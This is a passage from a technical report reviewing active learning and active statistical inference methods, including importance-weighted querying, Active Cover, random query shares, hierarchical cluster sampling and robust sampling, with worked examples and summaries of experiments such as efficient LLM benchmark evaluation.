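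The results on four existing datasets were mixed. On a handwriting dataset, one classifier did better with the weighted labels than with randomly chosen ones, and another did about equally well. On a mushroom dataset, the weighted labels were about as good as randomly chosen ones, while uncertainty sampling was much worse. But on simulated lung cancer data, some classifiers did worse with the weighted labels. Ignoring the weights improved those results but made others worse.

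Van Tulder and Loog also looked for conditions that would guarantee reusability on every problem. Such a guarantee requires that the new class contain only candidates from the old one and that it keep the old class's best candidate. A tester who only removes bad candidates from a list meets both conditions. Adding a new candidate violates the first, so the old data may still help but are not guaranteed to beat a random sample.

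The tester can then combine the old data with new queries. *Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) does this with multiple importance sampling, which combines labels collected under different query probabilities. In a common version, each label's weight is one over its average query probability across the rounds. Suppose the tester queried a region with probability 0.1 in the first 1,000 inputs and with probability 1 in the next 1,000. The average is 0.55, so every label from that region gets a weight of about 1.8, instead of 10 for the old labels and 1 for the new ones. This keeps a few old labels from dominating the estimate.

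The *Active Learning* slides also describe a way to decide when the class needs to change. The learner starts with a simple class, and someone searches for an input that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Finding such an input shows that the class is inadequate, so the learner moves to a richer class. This can reduce the number of labels exponentially, but it requires someone who can find these inputs.

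### Active Cover: fewer queries, less reusable data

Huang, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, addressed a different weakness. IWAL-CAL and similar methods query nearly every input on which two good candidates disagree, even if the answer would reveal very little. Their algorithm, Active Cover, instead chooses query probabilities inside the disagreement region by solving an optimization problem. It makes the probabilities as small as possible while keeping the estimated difference between each candidate and the current leader precise enough. For a candidate h and leader ĥ, the constraint is

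E[1(h(X) ≠ ĥ(X)) / P(X)] ≤ B(h)

where P(X) is the query probability and the average counts only inputs in the disagreement region. The left side measures the variance that the weights add to the comparison. The limit B(h) is looser for candidates that are already doing badly, since the learner doesn't need to know exactly how bad they are. A minimum on P(X) keeps the weights from becoming too large.

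Huang and colleagues illustrate Active Cover's advantage over IWAL-CAL with an example in which only a small fraction of inputs are informative. On those inputs, the best candidate is always right and the others predict at random. On each of the remaining inputs, the label is a coin flip and only one candidate disagrees with the best one. IWAL-CAL keeps querying these remaining inputs, but Active Cover queries them with a probability that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs seen, because each candidate disagrees with the current best candidate on very few of them. Over n inputs, Active Cover makes about √n times fewer queries than IWAL-CAL.

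Active Cover, like DHM, uses the leader's predictions as labels outside the disagreement region. Its data are therefore biased, and a tester can't freely reuse them for new candidates. The version in Vowpal Wabbit (*active_cover.cc*) works the same way. It keeps 12 extra classifiers by default and uses their disagreements with the leader to set the query probabilities.

Huang and colleagues compared an online approximation of Active Cover with four variants of IWAL-CAL on 22 datasets of between about 1,000 and a million examples. They ran each algorithm on nine random orderings of each dataset, with budgets from 10 to 10,240 labels. They scored each algorithm by the area under its curve of test error against the logarithm of the number of queries, so early improvements counted heavily. The table gives the average reduction in this area relative to a passive learner with default settings.

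| Algorithm | Best settings for each dataset | Best single setting for all |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cover | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| IWAL-CAL | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| IWAL-CAL, threshold adjusted to the error | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| IWAL-CAL with filled-in labels | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Both changes | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The versions with filled-in labels always query an input whose gap is below the threshold, and otherwise use the leader's prediction as its label. Comparing them with the weighted versions gives a rough estimate of how much the score drops when the data is kept reusable. Filling in labels improved the score by at most 1.2 percentage points, and in one comparison it made no difference.

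The settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Active Cover did best when Huang and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset, but with a single setting it was no better than a tuned passive learner. Someone using active learning to save labels usually has no labeled validation data for tuning, so the right-hand column is closer to what they can expect. Even for that column, Huang and colleagues picked the setting that worked best on these same datasets. The results varied a lot with the order of the data. With a single setting, the two weighted versions of IWAL-CAL started badly but did better than the other algorithms after about 100 queries.

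## Reserving a share of queries for random draws

IWAL-CAL and Active Cover calculate a separate query probability for every input. A simpler scheme needs only one number, the random share λ. With probability λ, the learner draws its next query at random from the target distribution. Otherwise, it chooses the query using an adaptive rule such as uncertainty sampling. The scheme is passive learning at λ = 1 and purely adaptive at λ = 0.

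Random queries are useful for three reasons. They reach regions that the adaptive rule would never query. They also set a minimum query probability, which keeps the importance weights bounded. And if the learner leaves some of them out of training, it can use them to check the result.

### Why reaching every region is not enough

In Dasgupta's four-group example, drawing even 10% of queries at random soon produces labels from the small plus group that contradict the worse cutoff, w. But if the learner counts all its labels equally, it usually still chooses w.

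Suppose the adaptive queries gather around w. Half of them return minus and half plus, and w is right about all of them. The best cutoff, w\*, predicts plus there, so it is wrong about half. On the random queries, w is wrong 5% of the time and w\* 2.5%. Per query, w therefore gains (1 − λ)/2 on the adaptive part and loses λ/40 on the random part. The learner prefers w\* only if

λ/40 > (1 − λ)/2, which means λ > 20/21

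or about 95%. With λ = 10% and 10,000 queries, w makes about 50 mistakes and w\* about 4,525. Collecting more labels doesn't help, since both totals grow in proportion.

A learner that starts at w\* stays at this better cutoff, because its adaptive queries gather around w\*, where w mislabels about half of them. The random queries can move a learner from w to w\* only early, before it has collected many adaptive labels.

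Coverage does limit the damage when the candidates are nearly right everywhere. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyzed learners that fit numerical predictions without weights. Their bound on the squared error multiplies the best candidate's largest squared misfit, and other terms, by the largest ratio of an input's probability in the target distribution to its probability in the training data. Drawing a share λ of queries at random keeps this ratio at or below 1/λ. If the best candidate is off only slightly everywhere, multiplying its squared misfit by ten may be acceptable. In the four-group example, w\* is completely wrong about half of the mixed group, so a bound of this kind is not useful.

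### Bounded weights

Weighting the labels removes the bias for any λ above zero. If P(x) is the target distribution and A(x) the distribution of the adaptive queries, an input's weight is

P(x) / (λP(x) + (1 − λ)A(x))

which is never more than 1/λ. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling. As *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) explains, it guarantees a bounded variance, but a share close to 1 gives up the benefit of a good adaptive rule.

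Suppose the learner makes 1,000 queries with λ = 10%, and all its adaptive queries fall at random within the mixed group. It gets about five labels from the small plus group, each with a weight of 10, which gives w a total of 50 weighted mistakes. It gets about 452 minuses from the mixed group, each with a weight of 0.055, which gives w\* a total of 25. These are the expected totals for 1,000 random labels, so the learner correctly prefers w\*.

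This is multiple importance sampling again, except that the labels come from the random draw and the adaptive rule instead of from successive rounds. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) notes that it has lower variance than weighting each label using only the probability under the rule that selected it.

### What the repair costs

In the example, all the evidence against w comes from only five labels, so the weighted totals vary a lot from run to run. The following calculation, which is new to this report, uses the group sizes to work out how many labels a reliable comparison needs.

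For each input, let D be 1 if only w is wrong, −1 if only w\* is wrong, and 0 otherwise. On a random input, D is 1 with probability 0.05 and −1 with probability 0.025. Its mean is 0.025 and its variance is 0.075 − 0.025² ≈ 0.0744. The total over n inputs is two standard deviations above zero when

n = 4 × variance / mean²

For a passive learner this gives about 480 labels. (The earlier figure of 1,070 was for three standard deviations.)

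Now suppose a learner on a stream queries every input in the mixed group and each other input with probability p = 0.1. It weights every label by 1/p, so the mean stays at 0.025. The variance becomes

0.05/0.1 + 0.025/1 − 0.025² ≈ 0.524

which is seven times as large. The learner needs about 3,360 inputs from the stream and queries 14.5% of them, or about 490. The weights lead it to w\*, but it uses as many labels as a passive learner. Only about 17 of those labels come from the small plus group.

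A learner that queries only the two small groups, with probability 1, needs about 480 inputs and 48 labels. Active learning can offer this saving in labels here, but the weighted learner loses all of it by concentrating on the wrong group.

In the 490-label case, the random share is about 69%, because that fraction of the queries would have happened at a flat rate of 0.1 everywhere. The next table gives the number of labels for other shares. One column is for an adaptive rule that queries only the mixed group, and the other is for a rule that covers both small groups.

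| Random share λ | Adaptive queries in the mixed group only | Adaptive queries in both small groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 480 | 480 |
| 90% | 410 | 250 |
| 50% | 650 | 87 |
| 20% | 1,610 | 58 |
| 10% | 3,210 | 52 |
| 0% | never succeeds | 48 |

Reserving 10% of queries for random draws adds only four labels when the adaptive rule is good. When the rule is bad, the same share still leads to the right answer but takes nearly seven times as many labels as passive learning. The best share for the bad rule is about 90%, which still uses only 15% fewer labels than passive learning. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes a similar asymmetry. Mixing in random draws keeps the variance from rising much above that of purely random sampling, but the variance can still be much higher than that of the best available rule.

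Someone who doesn't know which column applies might choose λ = 50%, which requires 87 labels in one case and 650 in the other. Later methods try to set the share from the data instead.

### Keeping some labels untouched

Suppose a learner is stuck at w, which has 5% error, and its adaptively chosen labels don't reveal that error. If the learner also draws 59 random labels, w has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong. A mistake would show that w is imperfect, but not that another cutoff is better. Telling w from w\* with random labels alone still takes about 480 of them.

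Labels used to correct the fit can't also provide a fair check of the result, so a tester who wants both has to split the random queries between the two uses. The tester can then check every candidate goal on a list at once with the queries kept out of the fit.

### Random draws inside chosen clusters

A learner can also choose a region and draw at random within it. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, developed a method that does this. It starts with a pool of unlabeled inputs and arranges them in a tree. The top of the tree is one cluster containing the whole pool, which splits into smaller and smaller clusters down to single inputs. Dasgupta gives three rules for querying:

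1. The learner chooses a cluster and receives the label of an input drawn at random from it.
2. It can change its set of clusters only by splitting them.
3. The way a cluster splits can't depend on the labels seen so far.

The random draws give an unbiased estimate of the proportion of each label in a cluster. The other two rules let the learner reuse its labels, because a random draw from a cluster is also a random draw from whichever smaller cluster it falls into. If the learner could split clusters after seeing the labels, it could put a boundary around a few pluses and mistakenly conclude that the region was all plus.

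To estimate its overall error, the learner multiplies each cluster's estimated error by the cluster's share of the pool. These shares serve as importance weights, so the mixed group still counts for only 5% of the total even if the learner queries it a thousand times.

Dasgupta and Hsu follow the method through the four groups. The learner starts with cluster 1, the whole pool, which is about half plus and half minus. If cluster 2 contains the two groups on the left and cluster 3 the two on the right, cluster 2 is 90% minus and cluster 3 is 95% plus. A few random labels show that both are purer than the whole pool, so the learner replaces {1} with {2, 3}. It then splits cluster 3 into cluster 4, the mixed group, and cluster 9, the large plus group, which gives {2, 4, 9}. It finds that cluster 9 is almost pure and nearly stops querying it.

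One version of the method chooses a cluster with probability proportional to its size times an upper bound on its error. If the bounds are accurate, this product is 50% × 10% = 5% for cluster 2 and 5% × 50% = 2.5% for cluster 4, the mixed group. Cluster 2 therefore receives twice as many queries as cluster 4, and one in ten of cluster 2's queries lands in the small plus group. Once the learner has split both clusters into pure parts, it can label the whole pool correctly, and a cutoff fitted to those labels is w\*.

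But stopping too early can do harm. If the learner stops at {2, 4, 9} and gives each cluster its majority label, it labels every point in the small plus group as minus. The cutoff that best fits these labels has a true error of 7.5%, which is higher than w's.

Dasgupta and Hsu proved a bound for the simplest version, which chooses clusters in proportion to their size. Suppose the tree contains m clusters that together cover the pool, and giving every input its cluster's majority label mislabels at most a fraction η of the inputs. With their usual settings, about m/η labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are enough to label the pool with an error of at most 4η. If the m clusters are pure, the error is at most η. The four groups can be covered by five pure clusters, so η = 1% gives about 500 labels. The remaining mistakes could change the comparison between w and w\* by at most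 two percentage points, so w\* would still be better.

This bound doesn't depend on the hypothesis class, so the completed labels can train any kind of classifier. But if the labels are unrelated to the tree's clusters, m is large and the bound is weak.

Choosing clusters adaptively can also be worse than random sampling. Suppose two clusters are equally large, and A has 5% minority labels while B has 50%. The adaptive learner queries B ten times as often as A. If splitting A would remove all its errors but no split can improve B, the queries to B are wasted. Dasgupta and Hsu show that the loss is limited, because either the learner queries the clusters that need splitting at least half as often as a random learner would, or its error is already at most twice that of the good set of clusters, apart from sampling error.

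In a favorable case, every impure cluster splits into one pure and one impure half. The adaptive learner's error then falls roughly like 1/n² after n queries, compared with 1/n for random sampling. Reaching an error of one in 10,000 would take about 100 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner could need even fewer if it never queried clusters that looked pure, but Dasgupta and Hsu kept some queries for those clusters because they might be impure.

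They tested the method on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The tree contained a set of 50 clusters whose majority labels were wrong for about 12% of the images. In ten runs, the learner needed 400 queries on average to find a set at least that good. They then trained a classifier on the completed labels. With few queries, it did better than classifiers trained on random samples or on inputs close to the decision boundary. After slightly more than 2,000 labels, querying near the boundary did better. By then, the cluster method was mostly querying digits that are easy to confuse, such as 3, 5 and 8.

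Querying near the boundary even seemed to give a lower error than training on every label. Dasgupta and Hsu attribute this to "fortunate sampling bias". Their method aims to match the result of training on every label, so it avoids helpful biases as well as harmful ones.

The advantage was larger for finding rare categories. In a collection of 43,500 records from seven classes, the smallest class made up 0.014%, or about six records. Finding an example of every class took 880 queries with the cluster method and more than 8,000 with random sampling. Clustering newsgroup posts was harder, because raw word counts gave poor clusters and the researchers had to process the text first.

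### Letting the random share shrink

Fewer random queries may be desirable as a learner becomes more confident. In *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) worked out how reducing them affects the guarantee for weighted data. They studied contextual bandits, where an agent sees a situation, chooses an action and observes only that action's outcome. The same analysis applies to active learning if the action is the choice of which input to query.

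Suppose the random share at query t is t^(−β), for some β between 0 and 1. For classes that are not too complex, Bibaut and colleagues proved that the excess error after T queries falls at least as fast as T^(−(1−β)/2), up to constants. An earlier analysis gave only T^(−(1/2−β)), which does not shrink as T grows once β reaches one half. The new rate matches a known lower bound for learning which actions to take.

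The table shows what this means for three values of β. The last column ignores constants.

| β | Random share at query 100,000 | Random queries among the first 100,000 | Queries for an excess error of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5.6% | 7,500 | 215,000 |
| 1/3 | 2.2% | 3,200 | 1 million |
| 1/2 | 0.3% | 630 | 100 million |

If the share were constant, the last column would be 10,000 divided by λ. The number of random queries grows like T^(1−β), and the guaranteed error falls like one over the square root of that number. In the worst case, then, the learner can rely only on its random queries. This fits the four-group example, where labels from the mixed group could not replace those from the small plus group.

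The guarantee is better for squared error and a convex class. If the class is also simple, the excess error can fall almost as fast as T^(−(1−β)), which is nearly the square of the general rate.

The guarantee no longer holds at β = 1. A learner with a random share of 1/t makes only about 14 random queries in its first million. If its adaptive rule avoids the small plus group, the chance that it has queried no point from that group by then is roughly one half.

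Bibaut and colleagues also tested weighting on 51 datasets, each with 100,000 rounds and a random share of t^(−1/3) at round t. They fitted models to predict the outcomes and scored them on data collected by choosing actions at random. For two kinds of linear model, weighting by one over the probability of the chosen action clearly beat using no weights. For decision trees, weighted and unweighted fitting did about equally well. According to the researchers, linear models can't represent the true relationship, whereas trees come closer to it, so a biased sample harms trees less.

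How quickly the share should shrink also depends on how good the adaptive rule is. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) considers sampling rules that are learned from data. Its variance bound contains one term that grows with the learned rule's error divided by the share λ, and another, λ/(1 − λ), that comes from mixing in the fixed distribution. The share that gives the lowest bound therefore shrinks as the learned rule improves.

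### Adjusting the share after each exploration

*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* (Osugi, Kun and Scott, 2005) describes a learner that uses feedback to decide how often to explore. At each step, it either explores or queries the input closest to its current boundary. After exploring, it compares its predictions before and after adding the new label. It keeps exploring often if they changed a lot and explores less if they barely changed. The probability of exploring stays between 1% and 99%.

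The learner measures the change by the cosine s of the angle between its old and new predictions, and converts it to a score d = 3 − 4s. Identical predictions give −1, and a cosine of one half gives 1. The new probability of exploring is the old one times a learning rate times e^d. Taken literally, this formula multiplies the probability by at most 0.27 at the published learning rate of 0.1, so exploring could only become less likely. The learning rate may belong inside the exponent, which would also allow increases.

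The method did well on artificial checkerboards, where positive and negative inputs occupy alternating squares. A learner that queries only near its boundary can miss whole squares. Osugi and colleagues' learner was about as accurate as the alternatives at first and more accurate than them after 50 to 250 labels. On four ordinary datasets that needed little exploration, it did about as well as querying near the boundary. When the researchers flipped 5% to 20% of the labels on one of these datasets, it became more accurate than the other methods after 20 to 70 labels.

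These results support exploration only as a way to cover the input space. The learner explores by choosing the input farthest from those it has already labeled, instead of drawing one at random. This doesn't give every input a known chance of selection, so importance weights can't correct the sample. The checkerboards also suit a flexible classifier, which can fit nearly all the squares once it knows about them. No cutoff can fit the four groups that well, even when the learner knows about all of them.

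The feedback would be misleading there too. Suppose the learner has collected hundreds of labels around w and then finds its first plus in the small plus group. It still selects w, so its predictions don't change and it scores the exploration as useless. Osugi and colleagues recognized a version of this problem. When there are already many labels, one more may have little effect even if it reveals a new region, so they suggested adjusting the score for the number of labels.

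*Exploring the Frontier of Uncertainty Space* (Hu, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2010) compared two exploration methods with plain uncertainty sampling on datasets from a 2010 competition. In initial experiments, adding exploration helped on some datasets but not on others.

### Recent tests of mixed querying

Gupta and Lopez (2026), in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, tested mixtures of query strategies that always included random sampling, with each strategy receiving part of every batch. Their seven setups included image classification, predicting numbers and predicting the effects of genetic changes in cells.

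An equal split did better than random sampling in five of the seven. In one regression task, it reduced the squared error from 0.079 to 0.062, although the best single strategy reached 0.049. But on the CIFAR-10 image collection, mixing did worse than random sampling:

| Queries on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single strategy | 71.2% |
| Random only | 69.4% |
| Equal split of three strategies, including random | 67.8% |
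| Worst single strategy | 58.7% |

The split avoided most of the loss from choosing the worst strategy, but drawing a third of the queries at random was not enough to match random sampling. The best strategy also varied by task, and the worst one on CIFAR-10 was the best on both genetic tasks.

Gupta and Lopez's method, FractAL, adjusts each strategy's share of queries after each batch by estimating how much that strategy's labels improved performance on a separate validation set. It guarantees every strategy only about one query per batch. Among the methods that adapt their choice of strategy, only FractAL did better than random sampling in all seven setups, and it reached 70.2% in the CIFAR-10 comparison above. Its reliability depends on extra labels for the validation set, which had 1,024 examples in the image and regression tasks, where each batch had 500 queries, and 40 in the genetic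 tasks, where each batch had 35.

Tang and colleagues compared random sampling with three adaptive rules in problems where no candidate hypothesis was correct. One rule chose the most informative queries. Another also favored queries that made the sample resemble the target distribution. When the learner fitted a straight line to a curve, it predicted better with this second rule than with random sampling or the first rule.

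The third rule also favored inputs where the learner's errors from limited data might offset the errors built into its model. It did best in all three experiments. In two of them, locating a signal's source and modeling how a drug moves through the body, its sample was also the least representative of the four. An unrepresentative sample can therefore be better than a random one when its bias counteracts the model's, but the learner has to estimate where that will happen.

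The best random share can be hard to identify even by trying several. *EV9V* (2026) tested shares from 10% to 100% in a system that chose segments of heart ultrasound videos, rather than inputs to label. The system picked either a random segment or the one it was most certain about. A random share of 10% did worst. The best share was 80% on the validation data but 40% on the test data.

Comparisons with random sampling also need repeated runs. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that the reported performance of random sampling has differed by as much as 13% between studies using the same dataset and settings. A single random run could therefore make a mixed strategy look much better or worse than it is.

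## Setting the random share from data: robust active inference

On the four groups, the best random share was about 90% with one adaptive rule and zero with the other, so no fixed share suits both. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) fit the share to data in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They estimate a single quantity, such as the average label over the target distribution, from a few queried labels and a model's predictions for all the inputs. This is a simpler task than choosing a hypothesis. A tester sometimes needs to estimate an average too, such as the fraction of situations in which a system departs from a candidate goal.

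### Predictions plus a weighted correction

The estimator comes from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*. There are n unlabeled inputs, a budget for querying a fraction b of them on average, and a model that predicts the label of input x as f(x). The method queries input xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and Qᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. (The papers write π for the query probability.) The estimate of the mean label is

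(1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) + (Qᵢ/pᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))]

The estimate starts from the model's predictions and adds the weighted errors on the queried inputs. As in IWAL, Qᵢ/pᵢ has an expected value of 1, so on average the predictions cancel and only the true labels remain. This holds however bad the model is, provided that every pᵢ is above zero and the random decision to query doesn't depend on the label. If the model predicts 65% approval for a politician and the true figure is 30%, the corrections average −35 points.

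The formula reduces to IWAL's weighted estimate when the prediction is zero everywhere. It becomes prediction-powered inference if every input has the same query probability, and Li and colleagues use this version as their uniform baseline.

A bad model still makes the estimate noisier. Its variance is

(1/n) · (Var(Y) + E[(Y − f(X))² · (1/p(X) − 1)])

Let e²(x) be the model's mean squared error on inputs like x. The choice of queries affects the variance only through the mean of e²(x)/p(x). For a given budget, that mean is smallest when p(x) is proportional to e(x), the typical size of the error. An input where the errors are five times as large should therefore be five times as likely to be queried.

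Since e(x) is not known in advance, Zrnic and Candès approximate it with the model's own uncertainty, or with a second model trained to predict the size of the errors. This approximation is risky when the model is overconfident. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to answers that are wrong one time in ten, the method hardly ever queries those inputs, and the rare query that finds a mistake gets a very large weight. To guard against this, they mix in uniform queries. They tune the random share on historical data if they have any, and use 50% when they train the model as they collect labels.

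### An example with two strata

Suppose the inputs fall into two equally large groups, or strata. The model's mean squared error is 0.04 in the easy stratum and 0.25 in the hard one, and the budget covers 10% of the inputs. Under uniform sampling, the mean of e²/p is

½ · (0.04/0.1 + 0.25/0.1) = 1.45

An overconfident model might take its errors in the easy stratum to be almost zero, which leads to query probabilities of 0.01 there and 0.19 in the hard stratum. The model is right about which stratum is harder, but the mean rises to

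½ · (0.04/0.01 + 0.25/0.19) = 2.66

An even mixture of the two rules has probabilities of 0.055 and 0.145 and gives 1.23. That is better than either rule alone and almost as good as the best possible rule, which gives 1.225.

Li and colleagues measure such differences by the effective sample size, the number of uniformly chosen labels that would give the same variance. In this example, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of 546 when chosen by the overconfident rule and 1,183 when chosen by the even mixture.

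An even mixture can also be worse than uniform sampling. If the model had the strata the wrong way round, with probabilities of 0.19 in the easy stratum and 0.01 in the hard one, the mean would be 12.6. The even mixture would reduce it to 2.41, but 1,000 labels would still be worth only about 600 uniformly sampled ones. Any other mixture would also be worse than uniform sampling.

### Paths from active to uniform sampling

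Li and colleagues consider a whole family of rules between the two extremes. A budget-preserving path is a continuous series of query rules that starts at the active rule (λ = 0), ends at the uniform rule (λ = 1) and has the same expected number of queries throughout. Two such paths are

- linear: p_λ(x) = (1 − λ) · p(x) + λ · b
- geometric: p_λ(x) proportional to p(x)^(1−λ) · b^λ, rescaled to meet the budget.

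On the linear path, λ is the random share, and no query probability falls below λb. On the geometric path, λ controls how much the query probabilities differ. The overconfident rule is 19 times as likely to query one stratum as the other. At λ = 0.5, the geometric path reduces this ratio to √19, about 4.4.

The table gives the mean of e²/p in the two-stratum example with the overconfident rule.

| λ | Linear path | Geometric path |
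|---|---|---|
| 0 (active) | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 1 (uniform) | 1.45 | 1.45 |

In this example, both paths pass through the best possible rule, at λ = 0.52 and λ = 0.69, because with two strata the budget leaves only one probability to choose. With more strata, a path will usually miss the best rule. In a comparison of three paths on survey data, the geometric path gave the largest effective sample size, and Li and colleagues recommend it as the default.

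On the linear path, some mixture is better than uniform sampling whenever the active rule tends to query inputs more often when their squared errors are larger. The overconfident rule does this, but the rule with the strata reversed does not.

### Fitting λ, and what the theorem guarantees

The procedure has four steps:

1. Query every input in an initial "burn-in" batch, which counts toward the budget.
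2. Use these labels to fit an estimate ê²(x) of the model's squared error.
3. For each λ on a grid from 0 to 1, average ê²(xᵢ)/p_λ(xᵢ) over the inputs. This takes no further labels.
4. Choose the λ with the lowest average and make the remaining queries with that rule.

The variance has a single minimum along each path, so the search is easy. Grid steps of 0.1 worked about as well as steps of 0.01.

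By Theorem 1, if the fitted λ converges to the best value, λ\*, as n grows, then the estimate is approximately normal around the true value, and its limiting variance is no larger than that of active or uniform sampling. The fitted λ converges if ê² converges to e², λ\* is unique, the error estimates stay bounded, and the query probabilities stay above some floor.

Li and colleagues describe their method as "never worse" than uniform sampling, but the theorem proves this only in the limit and under that assumption. With a small burn-in sample, a bad ê² can lead to a λ that performs worse than uniform sampling. The final estimate would still be unbiased, but its confidence interval would be wider than necessary.

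The burn-in sample can also miss a region, just as a small first sample from the four groups often misses the small plus group. The error model is then fitted without any evidence of mistakes in that region.

Fitting λ is useless if the active rule already sets p proportional to ê, which is a natural choice. The search evaluates rules using ê, and this rule would be the best one if ê were correct, so the search always returns λ = 0. In the two-stratum example, a model that estimates its errors in the ratio 1 to 19 would keep the overconfident rule.

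### Allowing for a wrong error estimate

To prevent this, Li and colleagues choose λ for the worst case over a set of possible mistakes in ê². If uᵢ is the mistake at input xᵢ, they solve

minimize over λ the maximum over u of (1/n) Σ (ê²(xᵢ) + uᵢ)/p_λ(xᵢ), subject to √(Σ uᵢ²) ≤ c

The worst mistakes are largest where the query probability is smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they add (c/n) · √(Σ 1/p_λ(xᵢ)²) to the average, so the method in effect penalizes large weights. It matches the simple fit when c = 0 and approaches uniform sampling as c grows.

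How well this works depends on c. Suppose the model in the two-stratum example correctly estimates its typical error in the hard stratum as 0.5, but estimates it in the easy stratum as 0.5/19, or about 0.026, when it is really 0.2. The next table shows the λ that the worst-case method picks on the linear path for different values of c.

| c, compared with the actual mistake in ê² | λ | True mean of e²/p |
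|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.66 |
| One tenth | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| Ten times | 0.87 | 1.35 |

The rule is worse than uniform sampling, which gives 1.45, if c is ten times too small, but still better than uniform sampling if c is ten times too large. In this example, too much caution does less harm than too little.

Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation and acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the set of mistakes they allow. Theorem 1 covers this version only if the allowance for mistakes fades as the data grow, because otherwise λ need not converge to λ\*.

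They also built an artificial test in which the error estimate ê was too low in the middle of the input range and too high elsewhere. The test had 7,000 inputs and 1,400 queries. Active sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213, and the robust method had 1,491. Allowing for mistakes in ê only in the middle region raised this to 1,495, so knowing where ê was too low hardly helped.

### Tests on surveys, census data and text

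Li and colleagues compared uniform, active and robust sampling on three kinds of real data, with 500 trials per setting and 90% confidence intervals.

The first task was to use a Pew Research Center survey to estimate the share of Americans who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. When the predictive model had little training data, active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling, and it varied much more between trials. Robust sampling did better than both. All three methods reached the intended 90% coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value).

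In another version of this task, the active rule was proportional to ê. Active sampling had much higher variance than uniform sampling when the burn-in sample was small, and lower variance only once it was large enough. Robust sampling was at least as good as both at every burn-in size. The fitted λ fell as the burn-in sample grew, which moved the method from nearly uniform sampling toward active sampling.

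The results were similar for the relationship between age and income in 2019 census data from California. In the text experiments, the language model GPT-4o made the predictions, and the active rule queried human labels in proportion to one minus the model's stated confidence. The researchers estimated the share of right-leaning news articles, the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Because the stated confidence was often too high, active sampling tended to produce wide intervals. Robust sampling was almost never worse than either alternative.

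Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, report results for active sampling on the same survey and census data, averaged over budgets of 100 to 1,000 labels with 5,000 runs for each. In two tasks, they deliberately shifted the model's predictions upward. The table's third column gives effective sample sizes calculated from their errors, assuming that variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

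| Task | Error compared with uniform sampling | Approximate worth of 100 labels | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and income | −42% | 300 | 89.4% |
| Biden approval | −9% | 120 | 89.5% |
| Trump approval | −10% | 120 | 89.1% |
| Biden approval, shifted | −11% | 130 | 89.0% |
| Trump approval, shifted | +86% | 30 | 87.7% |

In the last row, the model predicted 65% approval when actual approval was 30%. The intervals still covered the true value nearly as often as intended, but the active rule wasted about 70% of the labels.

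Skalnes and Oberst also found that biased predictions add error when a coin flip decides whether to query each input, because the number of queries is then random. Suppose a model overestimates every label by 35 points, and a run with a uniform rule queries 110 inputs instead of the expected 100. The correction is −38.5 points instead of −35. Fixing the number of queries in advance removes this error. On the shifted survey tasks, it reduced the overall error by 13% to 16% compared with coin flips, and it was not significantly worse in any of their 14 experiments.

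Even a default random share of 50% may be too low. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the Pew survey with different random shares. Purely uniform queries gave slightly narrower intervals than the 50% default, and the pattern was similar on two other real datasets and a synthetic one. They also proved that one method of learning the query probability ends up at the highest value the budget allows. But that method doesn't use the current input, so it can't direct queries to where the model makes mistakes.

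### Evaluating AI models with few questions

Active inference can do much better when there is plenty of relevant history. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) estimated the accuracy of language models on large benchmarks by asking only 2.5% to 25% of the questions. They used the results of 2,200 older models to predict which questions each of 2,200 newer models would get right. Their method updates these predictions after every answer and uses them to choose the next question. It draws a small share of the questions uniformly at random, and 5% worked well as a default on older models held out for tuning.

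With complete historical data, each question the method chose gave as much precision as four to five uniformly chosen ones. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 1,500 chosen questions gave intervals as narrow as 7,515 random ones. Part of this gain comes from the predictions alone, because the uniform baseline used none. Compared with the strongest alternative, which could use the older models' average results, the gain was 1.8 to 2.4 times. Coverage stayed close to the intended 95%, including for the newest models.

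The advantage depended on the historical results available. When the researchers kept only 0.1% of them, the gain over the alternatives was modest, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. On a benchmark with no history of its own, the method used predictions transferred from another benchmark, and each question it selected was worth at most 1.32 random ones. Wu and colleagues say that with no predictive information at all, their method can't be expected to improve on uniform sampling. A tester studying a new kind of system may have almost no such information.

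Later work gives the learner more freedom in choosing queries. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) chooses the query probabilities by solving an optimization problem instead of searching along a path. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, let the learner pick any input it has not already queried. Their guarantee requires a minimum query probability, which they ensure by mixing in uniform draws. On eight datasets, this method was usually more efficient than considering inputs in a fixed order, but adaptive choice sometimes gave worse estimates than uniform sampling.

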